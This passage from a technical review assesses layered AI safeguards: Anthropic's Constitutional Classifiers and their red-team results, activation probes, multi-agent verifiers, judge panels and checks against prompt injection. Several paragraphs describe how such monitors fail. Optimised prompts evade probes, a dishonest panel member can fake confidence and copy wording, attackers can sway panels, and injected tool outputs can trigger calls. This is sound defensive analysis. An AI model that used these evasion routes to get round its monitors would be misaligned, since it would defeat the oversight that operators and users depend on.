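The whole system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the original exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first published version.

| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
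|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% with the first published version to 0.05% with the final system. The final system refused about a third less than the researchers' rebuilt version of the previous generation, but more than the two intermediate systems. All of these rates are very low, and some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the false positive rates should be even lower.

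In adaptive red-teaming, people attacked the defended model through an API for an estimated 1,736 hours, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack answered all eight questions.

Finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts does not show that the final system is the most robust of the four. If its discovery rate were the same as the two-classifier system's, that many independent attempts would find at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would do so about 12% of the time. Experts outside the reward programme also broke the two-classifier system completely, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system may have weaknesses that only such attackers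 would find.

The second stage cannot catch an attack that the probe clears, so the probe must miss very few attacks. In a static test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, it missed about 1.4% when set to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary traffic. It should miss fewer at the looser setting used to escalate exchanges to the second stage. The probe's scores also correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with the external classifier worked well.

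Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results cast some doubt on this. Their middle-layer probe caught 89% of plainly harmful prompts to Vicuna-7B but none of those that a search had optimised against it. On Llama-2, it still caught 49% of the optimised prompts. Anthropic's probe reads every layer instead of one, but its red-teaming does not cover attackers who can compute the probe's score, because the attackers in those tests could not.

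### MAVERICK and independent errors

*MAVERICK* (Dong, Yao and Dong, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a system that checks whether references cited by a language model exist. Three agents check each reference using different evidence sources, thresholds and criteria. The system releases a reference only if all three agree and sends ambiguous cases to a person. Dong, Yao and Dong claim that requiring agreement avoids the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms.

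In a test on 5,094 references, the system gave a clear verdict on 93.4% and accepted none of the 1,280 fabricated ones. Dong and colleagues call accepting a fabricated reference a false positive, but for a verifier it is a miss. They report that the result is consistent with a joint miss rate of at most p³ = 0.0024%, or a miss rate p of 2.9% for each agent.

The cube is valid only if the agents' errors are conditionally independent. This means that, among fabricated references, one agent's mistake does not make another's more likely. The assumption fails if some fabrications are simply harder to detect. If all the errors fall on a hard share h of the fabrications and are independent within it, the joint miss rate is

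h(p/h)³ = p³/h².

If h is 20%, the miss rate is 0.06%, which is 25 times the claimed 0.0024%. At that rate, a test on 1,280 fabricated references would still find no misses about 46% of the time. Finding none is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 0.23%, nearly 100 times the claim. Confirming the claimed rate would take about 125,000 fabricated references without a miss.

Other panels give good reason to expect shared errors. For k judges with an average correlation ρ between their errors, the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence is roughly

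k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, which made nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

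MAVERICK's agents also consult different evidence, which is a better reason to expect them to make different mistakes. A direct test would count how often two of them accept the same fabricated reference. The trade-off remains because people have to decide the 6.6% of cases without a clear verdict. At the earlier estimate of $0.50 per review, this adds an average of 3.3 cents per reference. MAVERICK's evaluation used references fabricated by language models, not references that an attacker had designed to pass all three checks.

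### A classifier trained on several models' answers

A small program can also combine checks by learning how much weight to give each signal. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same questions and turned their answers into numerical features. These measured how close the answers' embeddings were, how many words the answers shared, each model's confidence, and its past accuracy on similar questions. A language model also scored the reasoning. An ordinary classifier then estimated which answer was most likely to be right.

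On 800 test questions from four benchmarks, the best version chose correctly 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. To measure what each signal contributed, Kallem removed it from a slightly weaker version.

| Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 59.1% |
| Without word overlap and text structure | 57.7% |
| Without reasoning scores | 57.0% |
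| Without confidence and past accuracy | 55.3% |
| Without embedding similarity | 54.0% |
| Embedding similarity only | 56.2% |

Embedding similarity was the most useful signal, but using it alone was only 0.6 points better than always using the best model. Without the reasoning scores, and so without any language-model judge, the classifier's lead was 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. The classifier also needs answers from three models, which triples the cost.

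The verifier is weak in absolute terms. About 22% of the answers it rated 80% to 90% likely to be right were wrong. One of the paper's illustrations is also impossible as written, because only three models answered, yet it describes two truthful answers as a smaller group than those repeating a myth.

Kallem did not test any attacks. A Byzantine member could report high confidence and imitate the other answers' wording, which would raise several of the features at once.

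### A panel whose verdict must pass a fixed rule

In *Conflicted Records* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026), the fixed check comes after the language models and can only reject. Their system, BiasGuard-D, handles texts that mix acceptable and unacceptable content, such as a hiring recommendation that describes a candidate's qualifications accurately but also generalises about age. One model argues for removing passages and another for keeping them. Both must write their claims in fixed fields that identify the passage in question. Three models from different companies then vote on each claim.

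A program checks the result against two rules. Every claim the panel upholds must lead to a matching instruction, and the passages to remove must not be nearly identical to the passages to keep, with a Jaccard similarity limit of 0.85. If the result breaks either rule, the system sets the verdict aside and uses a cautious fallback.

The second rule stopped 25.0% of the 76 verdicts that had passed the first rule in a test of age stereotypes, and 16.7% of the 36 that had passed it in a test of disability stereotypes. The program therefore found real contradictions that a majority vote had let through, and it needed no extra model calls to do so. But in every case except one, the two sides had marked the same text, so a test for identical text would have done almost as well. Subasi and Chudziak did not test contradictions in which the two sides use different words for the same content.

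A consistent verdict can still be wrong. On HaluEval's false answers, the second rule never stopped a verdict, so the fixed check added no protection beyond the models' own. None of the tests included an attacker. An attacker who persuaded the panel to uphold a coherent set of false claims would pass both rules.

The system's first stage uses the clearing arrangement, because texts that a first auditor does not flag skip the panel. For HaluEval, Subasi and Chudziak added a second auditor from another company and sent a text to the panel if either auditor flagged it. This caught 49 of 50 false answers but also flagged 24 of 50 correct ones. Requiring both auditors to flag a text would have removed about 92% of these false alarms but let 22% of the false answers skip the panel.

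### Signals that fail differently

Combining checks helps most when an attacker has to change different things to defeat each one. Checks on a text's meaning and vocabulary are a weak pair because both depend on the wording of the same text, which the attacker may control. For example, reversing cause and effect can leave the text's lexical conformity unchanged and may barely change its embedding.

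**Model confidence and internal activations** contain information that the text does not. In the earlier test on Qwen3-4B, a suffix that halved an activation classifier's detection rate barely affected a text classifier. The operator has to compute these signals directly because a Byzantine member can report false values. An attacker who knows about both classifiers can also search for a text that passes both.

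**Re-execution** tests what the agent does when its input changes. It could complement a judge like the one in Claude Code, which sees the user's request and the proposed call but not the tool outputs. MELON runs the agent a second time with the tool outputs but without the request, so it can reveal that an injected instruction caused a call that looks reasonable to the judge. Both could still miss a changed delivery address in an order the user wanted. None of these studies tested the two together.

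**Tests and proofs** are the checks least affected by how convincing a text is. In the OpenSSL case, running the program exposed an error that ten reviewers had endorsed. A failed test is a good reason to reject an output, but a passed test covers only the cases it ran, so the judge should still have to approve the output.

Formal proof checking is the best candidate for a check that takes little compute and can approve an output on its own. A correctly written proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, regardless of how the output is worded. An attacker could still exploit a formal statement that omits something the user needs, so someone has to check the statement before the software relies on the proof. Most emails, summaries and tool calls have no formal statement to prove.
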